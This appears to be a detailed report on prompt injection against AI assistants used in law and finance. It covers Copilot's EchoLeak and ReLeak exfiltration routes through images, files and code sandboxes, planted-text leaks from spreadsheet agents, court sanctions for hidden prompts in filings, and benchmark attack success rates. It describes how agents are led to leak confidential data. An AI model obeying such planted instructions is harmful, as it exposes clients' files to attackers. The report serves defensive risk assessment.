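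The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reported that the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters for fraudulent addresses were unlikely to catch it. An employee trained to check links would also have had little reason to hesitate. Microsoft fixed the flaw and rated it critical, but scored it only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while the US government's vulnerability database scored it 7.5. The difference may be due to the click. Microsoft's scoring, which appears in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), assumes that the victim has to do something, and removing that assumption alone raises the score to 7.5 under the standard formula. Taler describes no use of SearchLeak against a real customer.

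Varonis reported another Copilot flaw in August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with changes to Copilot's memory, the information it keeps from one conversation to the next. Microsoft fixed this flaw on its servers too. Altered memory is a separate concern because it may remain after the user closes the conversation.

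GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a catalog entry from March, records an "AI command injection" flaw in Copilot that could disclose information to an outsider. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw that month, it recorded no exploitation.

### Three more exits in ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's research team became Cato AI Labs. On December 3, 2026, the team published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented them as a sequel to EchoLeak, which the team had published almost eighteen months earlier.

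All three attacks began the same way as EchoLeak. An attacker emailed an employee, who left the email unopened, and Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary question about work. Copilot could then access anything the employee was allowed to see. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the attacks differed in how the data got out.

| Way out | How the data left | Fixed in 2026 | Catalog number |
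|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | A program that Copilot ran sent the data straight to an outside server | September 17 | CVE-2026-78501 |
| Creating files | Copilot saved a file containing a link, and Microsoft's background processing followed it | November 11 | CVE-2026-124132 |
| Showing images | The browser loaded an image through Bing, which passed the data on | November 15 | CVE-2026-124115 |

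Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), a Russian news report, that SearchLeak had used a channel similar to the image route, through Bing, but had needed at least one click. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by June. Cato reported its three findings between July 29 and August 20, so a closely related route was still open weeks later.

Data can also leave through the Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot can produce, because Microsoft's servers process new files in the background. In the researchers' tests, those servers sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody had opened the file. An employee watching the screen throughout the conversation would therefore not have seen any data leave.

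The code route uses Copilot's ability to write and run small programs, for instance to analyze a spreadsheet. Copilot runs them in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no network traffic in or out. The researchers were still able to send traffic out. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, and its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. A firm that had read the documentation closely before giving Copilot access to client files would reasonably have concluded that data couldn't get out this way.

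Antipov reports that the researchers directed AI agents that drew up tests, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. This kind of searching used to take up a specialist's time, so other teams, including hostile ones, can probably now do more of it.

Microsoft made all three repairs on its own servers. Cato knew of no affected customers or attacks outside its own research. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reported the same. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". Security specialists use "campaign" for a series of real attacks, and nobody has reported such a series using ReLeak.

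No victims are known, but customers could have missed an attack. In the image and file routes, Microsoft's servers made the final connection to the attacker, so a law firm that checked its own network records would probably have found only normal traffic to Microsoft. Microsoft is better placed to detect an attack, so its assurance about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than a customer's failure to notice anything.

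### Why closing one exit leaves others

All of these routes use ordinary features. People want their assistants to show pictures, create documents and run calculations, and they want Teams and Bing to fetch things from the web. Each of these features can also contact an outside server, which is all an attacker needs. Engineers knew about most of the underlying mistakes long before anyone connected a language model to a mailbox. With Bing, the language model gave attackers a new way to trick a trusted server into making a request on their behalf, a type of flaw that Taler points out is more than a decade old.

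The lists of approved sites failed for a related reason. They let a browser contact Bing because Bing is run by Microsoft, a trustworthy company. But Bing would fetch addresses that strangers supplied, so approving Bing in effect approved every server Bing could reach. The Teams service in EchoLeak created the same gap. In the Northgate example, allowing images only from trusted companies would therefore not have been enough. The firm would also have needed to know what those companies' servers do with the addresses they receive.

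Vendors have good reason to start by closing the routes through which data leaves. An engineer can close a particular route and test that it has stayed closed, but nobody can yet do the same for a model's tendency to follow planted instructions. The next attack can therefore begin in the same way and send data out by another route. Faisal reports Cato's view that Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's defenses against prompt injection blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks. Every new ability an assistant gains, such as creating files, also adds a possible route.

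Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That may be too harsh, and Cato sells security products. Several skilled teams now regularly look for flaws in Copilot, so the steady discoveries partly reflect their effort. Copilot's long record of flaws doesn't show that it is less safe than rival products, which may have had less scrutiny. The repairs also closed routes that attackers could have used. But a firm can't tell from past repairs how many routes remain, and the return of Bing suggests that even a known type of route can survive a repair.

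Because Cato reported all three ReLeak flaws by August 20, the image route stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it, and the file route for at least 83. EchoLeak took several months from report to publication. A deal like Northgate's could have opened and closed in that time. Keeping a flaw secret during repair is normal and protects customers from copycats, but a firm using the product in those months had no way of knowing it was exposed.

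Firms can build their own agents with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, and those agents can use the component that runs code in Copilot. Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the ReLeak flaws extended to these agents.

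## What has been documented so far in law and finance?

The public record on legal and financial tools, and on the documents that litigants and borrowers send in, is shorter and more mixed than the record on general office products such as Copilot and Gemini. Security researchers have made some legal and financial tools leak data in tests, and courts have caught people planting instructions in real filings to get a favorable answer. In the cases below, only testers used planted text to extract data, and they reported what they found.

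### What testers got the tools to do

Vincent AI is a legal research assistant from vLex, whose customers include eight of the top ten global law firms. In December 2025, the security company PromptArmor reported a flaw in it. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes an attack in which a lawyer uploads a document found online and asks a routine question about it. The document contains a passage in white text that includes web page code. Vincent AI repeats the passage in its answer, and the lawyer's browser runs the code instead of displaying it as text. The code covers the screen with a fake vLex login page, which sends any password typed there to the attacker.

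This case is an awkward example of prompt injection because the hidden passage resembled the material the lawyer had asked for, so the model could repeat it without going against any instruction. The more basic mistake was that the web page ran untrusted text in the model's answer as code. Web developers have known for decades that pages should not do this.

PromptArmor found that the tool's answers could run scripts in the lawyer's browser as well as display a false login page. Because vLex stored the conversations, a script could run again whenever someone reopened one. An attacker might have used such a script to steal the credential that keeps a user logged in, and then read client files on the platform. PromptArmor showed a script reading that credential but did not take any files. It reported no leak of data between customers, and vLex fixed the flaws before publication.

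PromptArmor advised firms to limit who can see collections that contain untrusted documents, which is easy to do. It also advised them to forbid uploads from unverified sources on the internet. This ban would have prevented the demonstrated attack, but a litigator can't apply it to the other side's exhibits.

In tests on spreadsheet assistants, confidential figures did leave the system. Ramp, a company known for corporate cards and expense software, makes an agent called Sheets AI that edits spreadsheets. PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a test in which a user had a confidential financial model in one tab of a workbook, imported industry growth statistics into another, and asked the agent to compare them. Hidden text in the statistics led the agent to insert a formula that loaded an image from the tester's server, with figures from the confidential model in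 the image's address. EchoLeak had used the same method in a chat window. Ramp's agent could edit the workbook without asking, so the user had no chance to reject the formula.

Analysts routinely compare a company's growth with its industry's, which requires outside figures. The task met all three of Willison's conditions even though no one had been careless.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on February 19, 2026, and followed up twice before Ramp acknowledged the report on March 14. Ramp fixed the flaw two days later. It said the first email had arrived while it was switching systems for handling such reports. Customers therefore remained exposed for 25 days after the first report, and most of that delay was administrative.

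PromptArmor had found a nearly identical flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Excel. It did ask users to approve edits, but the approval box did not show the formulas they were approving. Anthropic added a red warning that displays the full text of any formula that could contact an outside server. In May 2026, PromptArmor reported that ChatGPT for Google Sheets had leaked a financial model by running an external script, even though the user had switched off automatic edits.

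Human approval is the usual safeguard when an agent's job meets all three conditions, but here it failed in two ways. Claude's users could not see what they were approving. ChatGPT's users had a setting that appeared to require their consent, but the attack worked without that consent. A firm that relies on human approval should confirm that it is required for every action that can send data out, and that users see enough to make a decision.

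All the spreadsheet findings come from PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of vendors' AI products, but the fixes by Ramp and Anthropic are good evidence that those two flaws were real. PromptArmor says in an overview that every major spreadsheet platform has added AI features in the past two years, so there are probably other such flaws. The findings don't show that research services or expense-approval software have the same flaws, since these products read different documents and may have different ways of sending data out.

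Prompt injection in a spreadsheet or report can also do damage without leaking data. Antipov (2026), in *Минус половина бюджета за клик* ("Half the budget gone in one click"), describes a test in which hidden text made Copilot in Word halve every financial figure in a new report.

The record in finance is thinner than in law in that it consists entirely of researchers' tests. These tests show what an outsider's spreadsheet could do, but not that any borrower or counterparty has tried it. Part of the reason for the difference may be that court filings are often public and judges publish their decisions, while a bank that found a hidden instruction in a loan applicant's accounts would probably just turn down the loan, leaving no public record.

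### What litigants hid in their filings

On May 12, 2026, a labor court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding a prompt injection in white text in a petition. Their client was claiming unpaid wages and overtime. The fine was about R$84,000 ($16,500), a tenth of the value of the claim, which OAB-MT, the bar association of the state of Mato Grosso, put at about R$842,500. Bush and Gray describe the fine as the first reported court sanction for prompt injection in litigation.

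The judge was using Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps Brazil's labor judges draft decisions. Galileu detected the hidden text, raised an alert and blocked it from being processed. The court held that the lawyers had breached their duty of good faith by inserting the command, whether or not it worked, and referred them to the bar association.

The other side's software was at least as likely a target as the court's, although many accounts describe this as an attack on the court's. The hidden text called for a superficial response to the petition, and the defendant normally writes that response. Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, quotes the court's finding that the lawyers were aiming at AI used "by the opposing party or by the court itself". If the defendant's lawyers had asked an assistant to draft a reply, they might have received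 a weak one without knowing why. However, the defendant defaulted and offered no defense.

More Brazilian cases followed in June. A judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer R$32,800 for putting hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reported that the bar association in Rondônia suspended a lawyer suspected of the same thing, without waiting for the court's formal notice.

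The practice then reached Brazil's Supreme Court. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, reported in September that two justices had voted to fine a lawyer in the court's first such case. The lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish", while one of the justices, Cristiano Zanin, denied using AI to prepare his votes. On October 1, the other justice, Alexandre de Moraes, fined a second lawyer R$5,000. Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, reported that this lawyer was defending someone charged over the attempted coup of January 8, 2023. (RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) covered a Supreme Court fine in November, which may be the September case reaching its end.)

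The high number of cases in five months is at least as likely to come from Brazilian courts being unusually good at finding hidden prompts as from Brazilian lawyers using them unusually often. Courts that put petitions through AI software have a reason to look for hidden text, and in Pará the software itself checked for it. After the first case was in the news, other judges knew to check. In a technical note, CIJMG (2026), a policy unit of the Minas Gerais state courts, treats hidden prompts as a form of procedural fraud and considers judges' own caution in using AI the most effective barrier.

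In the Connecticut case, a plaintiff suing the New York Bariatric Group hid instructions in tiny white type. SC Media reported that it was believed to be the first documented attempt of this kind against an American court. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, someone at the court caught it without software, after noticing that two filings had more white space than the plaintiff's others and taking a closer look.

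Judge Walter Spader Jr. punished a plaintiff for hiding instructions to AI in court filings, although they could not have influenced the ruling because Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, said the text was an "audit" to find out whether the court was really reading the pleadings. The judge was not persuaded, because the plaintiff had hidden more text after an order that specifically warned against it, and again on the morning of the hearing. The plaintiff said these later messages were jokes. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the August 6 decision at length.

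Spader banned electronic filing but let the lawsuit continue on paper. The plaintiff made a fair objection, telling 404 Media that faint text on a paper page could still end up in the court's scans.

Connecticut had recently adopted a rule on AI in court filings, but the rule requires people to check the AI's output. Spader observed that nobody drafting it had imagined a litigant tampering with the AI's input. He relied instead on the court's general power to protect its own proceedings, and cited the decision from Pará, which he had read in a Google Gemini translation.

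His most useful warning for law firms is that an opponent's production, a witness statement or an expert report could carry hidden instructions as easily as a pleading. LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) extends the warning to due diligence and contract review.

404 Media also uploaded the plaintiff's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against it. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was a single attempt, and a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Rahman and Kim's tests, in which blunt instructions mostly failed.

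The cases in Pará and Connecticut show that parties to real disputes will plant instructions in documents they expect an opponent or a court to read. Neither instruction sought confidential information, so the cases are not examples of data theft.

The known cases are also probably the clumsy ones. In Connecticut, the white type left a suspicious gap that ordinary black type would not have. If an instruction in black type worked, the reader would receive a plausible answer and have little reason to investigate.

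In one American lawsuit, OpenEvidence, a medical information service, alleged that its rival Doximity had used direct prompt injection to extract the confidential instructions behind its AI product. Bush and Gray report that Doximity replied that the information could not be secret, since OpenEvidence itself had alleged that any member of the public could easily get it by asking. OpenEvidence later dropped the trade secret claim and continued on other grounds, and the case is on hold for mediation. No court has decided whether the allegation was true. Even if it was, it would be weak evidence about the safety of a client's files, because it concerned the product's own instructions.

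### How often people try it

Court cases can't show how common planted text is, because nobody knows how many filings have been checked. The nearest thing to a base rate comes from recruitment. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company. The study's detector first looked for text that a person could not see, such as text that was tiny or nearly the same color as the page. The language model GPT-5 then judged whether the hidden text was a deliberate attempt to influence screening software.

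The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. More than 90% of those contained no instruction. In these, applicants hid lists of skills, made-up experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement so that software searching for those words would find them.

This trick is older than the use of language models in hiring. In the collection that went back furthest, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

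They count hidden skills as prompt injection, under the name "data injection". A law firm worried about an assistant obeying an opponent needs the number of hidden instructions, which is much smaller. The study covered two collections of résumés:

| | Recent collection | Longer collection |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
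| Flagged for hidden text | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Share of flagged résumés with instructions | 9.5% | 4.3% |

Those shares work out to about 140 résumés with hidden instructions, or roughly one in 1,400. The share was higher in the recent collection, which suggests hidden instructions may be becoming more common, though the difference could also be due to the collections' different sources.

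The figure of 1% could be wrong in either direction. After checking samples by hand, the researchers estimated that about 86% of the detector's flags were correct, so some of the 2,030 were harmless design elements or leftovers from file conversion. But they describe 1% as a conservative minimum because the detector could also have missed some hidden text. They checked 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared and found none. However, finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, so the check can't rule out that the detectors missed more than they found. The figure also excludes any instructions written in plain sight.

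All the instructions were readable sentences. None resembled the computer-generated strings that Chang and colleagues used to push a hostile email into search results, so these applicants' methods were much less advanced than those in research papers.

The study also tested three general-purpose detection products on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. Two caught only 5 and 7 of the 100. The third caught 87, but it also flagged nearly all the harmless résumés, so its alarms were useless. Detectors of this kind look mainly for commands, so they can miss hidden text such as a list of programming languages. They might do better on hidden instructions in a contract, but these results give a firm planning to buy one no reason to assume so.

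Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job, and a firm cannot apply their rate to contracts or court filings. Applicants send out many résumés and risk little if one employer catches them. A lawyer who is caught may lose the right to practice, but a merger can be worth far more than a job offer. A rate per document is also of little use when one party supplies many of the documents. In the Northgate example, a single seller supplied all 6,000 documents in the data room, so the risk depends on whether that seller is willing to cheat.

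### Thefts that did not involve injection

Two incidents often come up in discussions of AI and confidential data, although neither involved tricking a model. The first was a data theft through Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connect Drift to other systems, particularly Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. For each connection, Drift holds an access token, a digital key that lets one program into another without a password.

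Thieves stole these tokens and used them from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. They also got into the email of a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that had been linked to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce canceled the tokens on August 20.

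The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, though people often omit "potentially" when they repeat the number. Bush and Gray, who classify the incident correctly, state that the attacker did not manipulate Drift's model. A model that resisted every planted instruction would therefore not have changed the outcome.

The second incident involved Filevine, a legal software company valued at more than $1 billion. In *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025), a security researcher describes finding a part of Filevine's system that required no login. It gave anyone who contacted it a token with full administrator access to a law firm's file store. To confirm that the token worked, the researcher searched the store for "confidential", got nearly 100,000 results and stopped.

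The post's title refers to more than 100,000 confidential files, a number that other accounts have repeated. That number is a count of search results, and the researcher did not open the files to see what they were. According to the post, the incident affected one law firm and no other Filevine customers, and the system was not in regular use. The researcher reported the problem on October 27, 2025, and Filevine confirmed the fix on November 21.

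A firm needs to know how a client's file was stolen because different causes need different repairs. Filevine needed a login check, and Drift's customers needed new tokens. Neither repair would have stopped the leak from Ramp's spreadsheet, where the user was properly logged in and the agent was authorized to read the figures. But all three cases show something Bush and Gray point out about Drift: an AI tool with permanent access to a firm's data amounts to a privileged account, so anyone who gains control of it, by theft or deception, can reach whatever the tool can.

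## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

Too few cases have been recorded in law and finance to calculate a success rate. The figures come instead from tests in which a developer or security company plants instructions and counts how often a model carries them out. In tests published since July 2026, attacks succeeded between 0% and more than 90% of the time. The best current models resist most attacks, but the same model can resist nearly all of them in one test and fail a third of the time in another.

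### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, and testers have to decide what to count as each. In the Northgate example, one tester might record a success when the assistant opened the board memo, another when it put the price into an image's address, and a third only when the attacker's server received the price. The third tester would report the lowest rate for the same assistant.

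The reported success rate depends on whether testers count attempts or tasks. Suppose a tester attacks each of 100 tasks ten times, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 3%. Many testers instead report the share of tasks in which at least one attempt worked. That share is also 3% if all 30 successes came from three tasks, but it is 30% if each came from a different task. The share of tasks is the figure that matters to an attacker who can keep trying, so a rate means little unless the tester also gives the number of attempts.

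Testers also choose which safeguards to leave on. Some test the model alone, and others test it inside a product with filters that screen incoming text or block suspicious actions. A legal software company that builds on someone else's model may not have the developer's filters, so an attack success rate measured with those filters could make the company's product look safer than it is.

### Office tasks under attack

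PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, uses the tasks closest to the work of a professional firm. PromptArmor started from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks modeled on real jobs, including those of lawyers and financial analysts. In one task, an agent analyzes a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. PromptArmor then added attacks based on ones its researchers had discovered. The attacker may try to steal data, install ransomware (which locks a victim's files until they pay), or tamper with a system, so the success rates cover more than data theft.

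PromptArmor ran the tests five times on each of 22 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
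| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Attacks mostly succeed less often against newer models. Grok's attack success rate fell by almost two-thirds between versions 4.5 and 4.7, and GPT-6 Astra's is less than a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But attacks succeeded more often against Kimi K3.1 Pro than against Kimi K3, so a firm can't assume that an upgrade will make its assistant harder to mislead.

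Some firms prefer to run a downloadable model on their own computers, so that client files never reach an AI company. DeepSeek publishes such models, and attacks succeeded against the two DeepSeek models tested 49.5% and 51.4% of the time. Running a model in-house may therefore make client files easier for an attacker to reach through a hostile document.

The difference between the two Gemini models at the top of the table could easily be chance. All the published percentages match whole numbers out of 210, so PromptArmor probably ran 42 tests five times on each model. If so, attacks succeeded 5 times against Gemini 4 Carbon, 9 times against Gemini 4 Argon and 21 times against Claude Fable 5.2.

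The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. They are about as wide as 210 independent runs would produce, but each test was run five times, and a model that fails a test once will probably fail it again. If all five runs of a test always ended the same way, there would be only 42 independent results, and the interval around Fable 5.2's 10% would be about ±9 points instead of ±4.2. The gap between the best models and Grok 4.5 is far too large for wider intervals to cast doubt on it.

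PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and presents their high success rates as a strength of its benchmark, so it has reason to favor attacks that work. It argues that older benchmarks use simplified tasks and attacks that no longer work on the best models. That criticism is fair, because a test that every model passes can't show which models are more resistant. The white text in the Connecticut filings would probably have succeeded much less often than the benchmark's attacks. The rates in the table also average over many industries, so the rate for legal or financial tasks could be higher or lower.

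### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

AI developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before or after release. OpenAI published the system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, the day it released both models to ChatGPT users worldwide. Business and Enterprise customers get Sol, and free users get Luna.

*OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* ("OpenAI: GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks"), a Chinese news report by 鲍, gives test results for the models Sol and Luna. Sol scored 99.99% and Luna 99.79% on putting the operator's instructions above the user's. On indirect prompt injection, Sol scored 97.13% and Luna 95.80%. If these scores are the share of attacks that failed, indirect attacks succeeded about once in 35 attempts against Sol (2.87%) and once in 24 against Luna (4.20%).

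The indirect figure is the relevant one for a firm that reads other people's documents, and for Sol it is almost 300 times the direct figure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* described a similar gap in August for the previous generation. Direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, and indirect attacks 3.77% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against the cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

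The August and October results suggest that Sol improved between generations while Luna got worse. That holds only if OpenAI used equally difficult attacks both times. It may not have, because the attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find prompt injections.

OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to train GPT-5.6, so the low scores in later tests with GPT-Red partly reflect how well the model has learned to resist the kind of attacks it was trained on. PromptArmor's attacks, which did not come from GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a third of runs. They also differed in other ways, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the gap.

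Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, gives results for 1,130 attacks in a test built by the security company Gray Swan. The success rate was 0.2% when the attacker had one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. The Decoder gives the fifteen-attempt rates for three other Anthropic models: 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced.

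The improvement over Opus 4.8 is large, but the lead over the other two may not mean much. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity, and their earlier versions also shared a model. If two versions of one model can differ by 0.2 points, a lead of 0.6 or 0.8 is weak evidence of a real difference.

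Opus 5's 2.0% is the success rate when the attacker gets fifteen attempts, while GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% appears to be an average over single attempts. Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% is the closer comparison, though even that is unfair to OpenAI if GPT-Red's attacks are harder than Gray Swan's. FrontierBreach used the same tests on every model, so it is a better basis for comparing them.

### How repeated attempts add up

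If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Opus 5, the probability p that a single attempt succeeds is 0.002, so fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. The measured rate was 2.0%, probably because the attempts were not independent. An attack that fails against a task often fails for a reason that persists on the next attempt, such as the model recognizing what the attacker wants.

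Rounding weakens this evidence, however. A published rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and at 0.15% the formula gives 2.2%, close to what Anthropic measured.

The pattern is much clearer in results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported from a system card released on February 5, 2026. In one test, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, as a person would. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight.

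Safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so they helped but did not come close to stopping a persistent attacker. These percentages match 11/14 and 8/14, which suggests the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards stopped the attacks in three more scenarios, and a slightly different choice of scenarios could have changed the result a lot.

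How much a published success rate would rise with more attempts depends on how successes are spread across tasks. In a hypothetical example, a model does 1,000 tasks. Attacks never work on 967 of them, and each attempt on the other 33 has a 6% chance of success. The overall success rate is 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen, the same as Opus 5's. More attempts could never raise it above 3.3%. If every task instead had an independent 0.2% chance per attempt, the rate would pass 18% by the hundredth attempt.

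That is reassuring for most users of such a model, but not for a firm whose daily work is one of the 33 tasks. Its risk would be 6% from a single attempt and about 60% from fifteen. An attacker who discovered which tasks were vulnerable would concentrate on them. A firm can't tell from a low average whether a model is slightly vulnerable on every task or badly vulnerable on a few.

Repetition in a real firm also differs from repetition in a test. Fifteen copies of the same instruction in one data room are closely related attempts, since the same model reads them during the same job. Hostile documents from fifteen unconnected parties would be closer to independent, but much less common. The formula should use the number of distinct attacks, which may be far smaller than the number of documents.

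### Earlier results, including a banking agent

In the same February system card, the attack success rate varied widely with the kind of work Opus 4.6 was doing. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, but more than one in six first attempts succeeded in the graphical interface. A screen full of web pages, messages and buttons gives an attacker many more places to put an instruction. VentureBeat argued that buyers should pay attention to these differences, which a single overall rate would have hidden.

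An earlier study, *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents During Task Execution* (Alizadeh et al., 2025), tested several models as agents at a fictitious bank. It used AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents do everyday jobs with tools, and planted instructions to disclose personal data that the agent had seen while working. On average, the attacks succeeded about 20% of the time across 16 tasks, and about 15% across a larger set of 48.

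Most of the models avoided disclosing passwords even when an attack had misled them, but they were more likely to disclose other personal data. This is a problem for banks, which must also protect balances and lists of payments, even though these look much less secret than passwords.

The attacks worked best when the user's task involved extracting data or authorizing something, because the planted request then resembled the task. Rahman and Kim later found the same pattern when they presented leaks as routine steps. This is a problem for financial firms, where extracting figures from documents is one of the main uses of an assistant.

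Some of AgentDojo's defenses cut the attack success rate to zero on the 16 tasks, but none of its built-in defenses prevented every leak on the larger set. A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of safety. This also applies to Opus 5's browser agent, against which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If Anthropic attacked each scenario once, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. More attempts per scenario would strengthen the result without making the scenarios more varied.

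The 2025 banking rates come from models that are now old, so they are unreliable estimates for current ones. The differences between kinds of data and between kinds of task are more likely to still hold.

### Why one model has so many rates

The security company NeuralTrust highlighted two results for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's original June system card. Sol scored 1.000 for robustness when it worked through connectors, which link it to outside services, and 0.910 when it used function calls, which let it operate developer-defined tools. If robustness means the share of attacks resisted, 0% of attacks succeeded in the connector test and 9% in the function-call test.

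| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, fifteen attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Connectors (June) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct attacks (August) | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks (August) | 3.77% |
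| GPT-5.6 Sol | Function calls (June) | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FrontierBreach | 33.3% |

These results differ, but they could all be correct. The difference between connectors and function calls suggests that how text reaches a model affects how the model treats it. Many legal and financial products use function calls to search a firm's files, so their makers should pay more attention to the 9% result than to the 0% result.

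Task length may also matter. PromptArmor's tasks have many steps, and each step that brings in new text is another chance for the model to wrongly treat some of it as an instruction. PromptArmor also ran every model at medium effort, a setting that affects how much the model reasons before acting. A developer that tests at a higher setting might get a different rate, although more reasoning does not always help. Opus 4.6 did badly in the graphical interface test even with extended reasoning on.

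Reported success rates also depend on which attacks are tested. Developers can train a model against the kinds of attack they know about, which lowers the success rate in their own tests more than in anyone else's. A fixed set of attacks has the same weakness, because models improve against it while attackers develop new methods. Security companies, by contrast, have an incentive to choose attacks that succeed, so their rates can be very different from the developers' even when both count honestly. The developers' figures are probably closer to what a clumsy or unlucky attacker would achieve, and PromptArmor's to what a skilled one would.

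### From a test result to a firm's own risk

TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments and are not the probability of a breach in a working system. The steps in a leak show why. For any one document, the chance that it causes a leak is roughly:

P(leak) = P(hostile) × P(read) × P(obeyed) × P(out)

The first term is the chance that the document contains a planted instruction. The second is the chance that the instruction reaches the model's context, the third is the chance that the model acts on it, and the last is the chance that private data gets out. Each term after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

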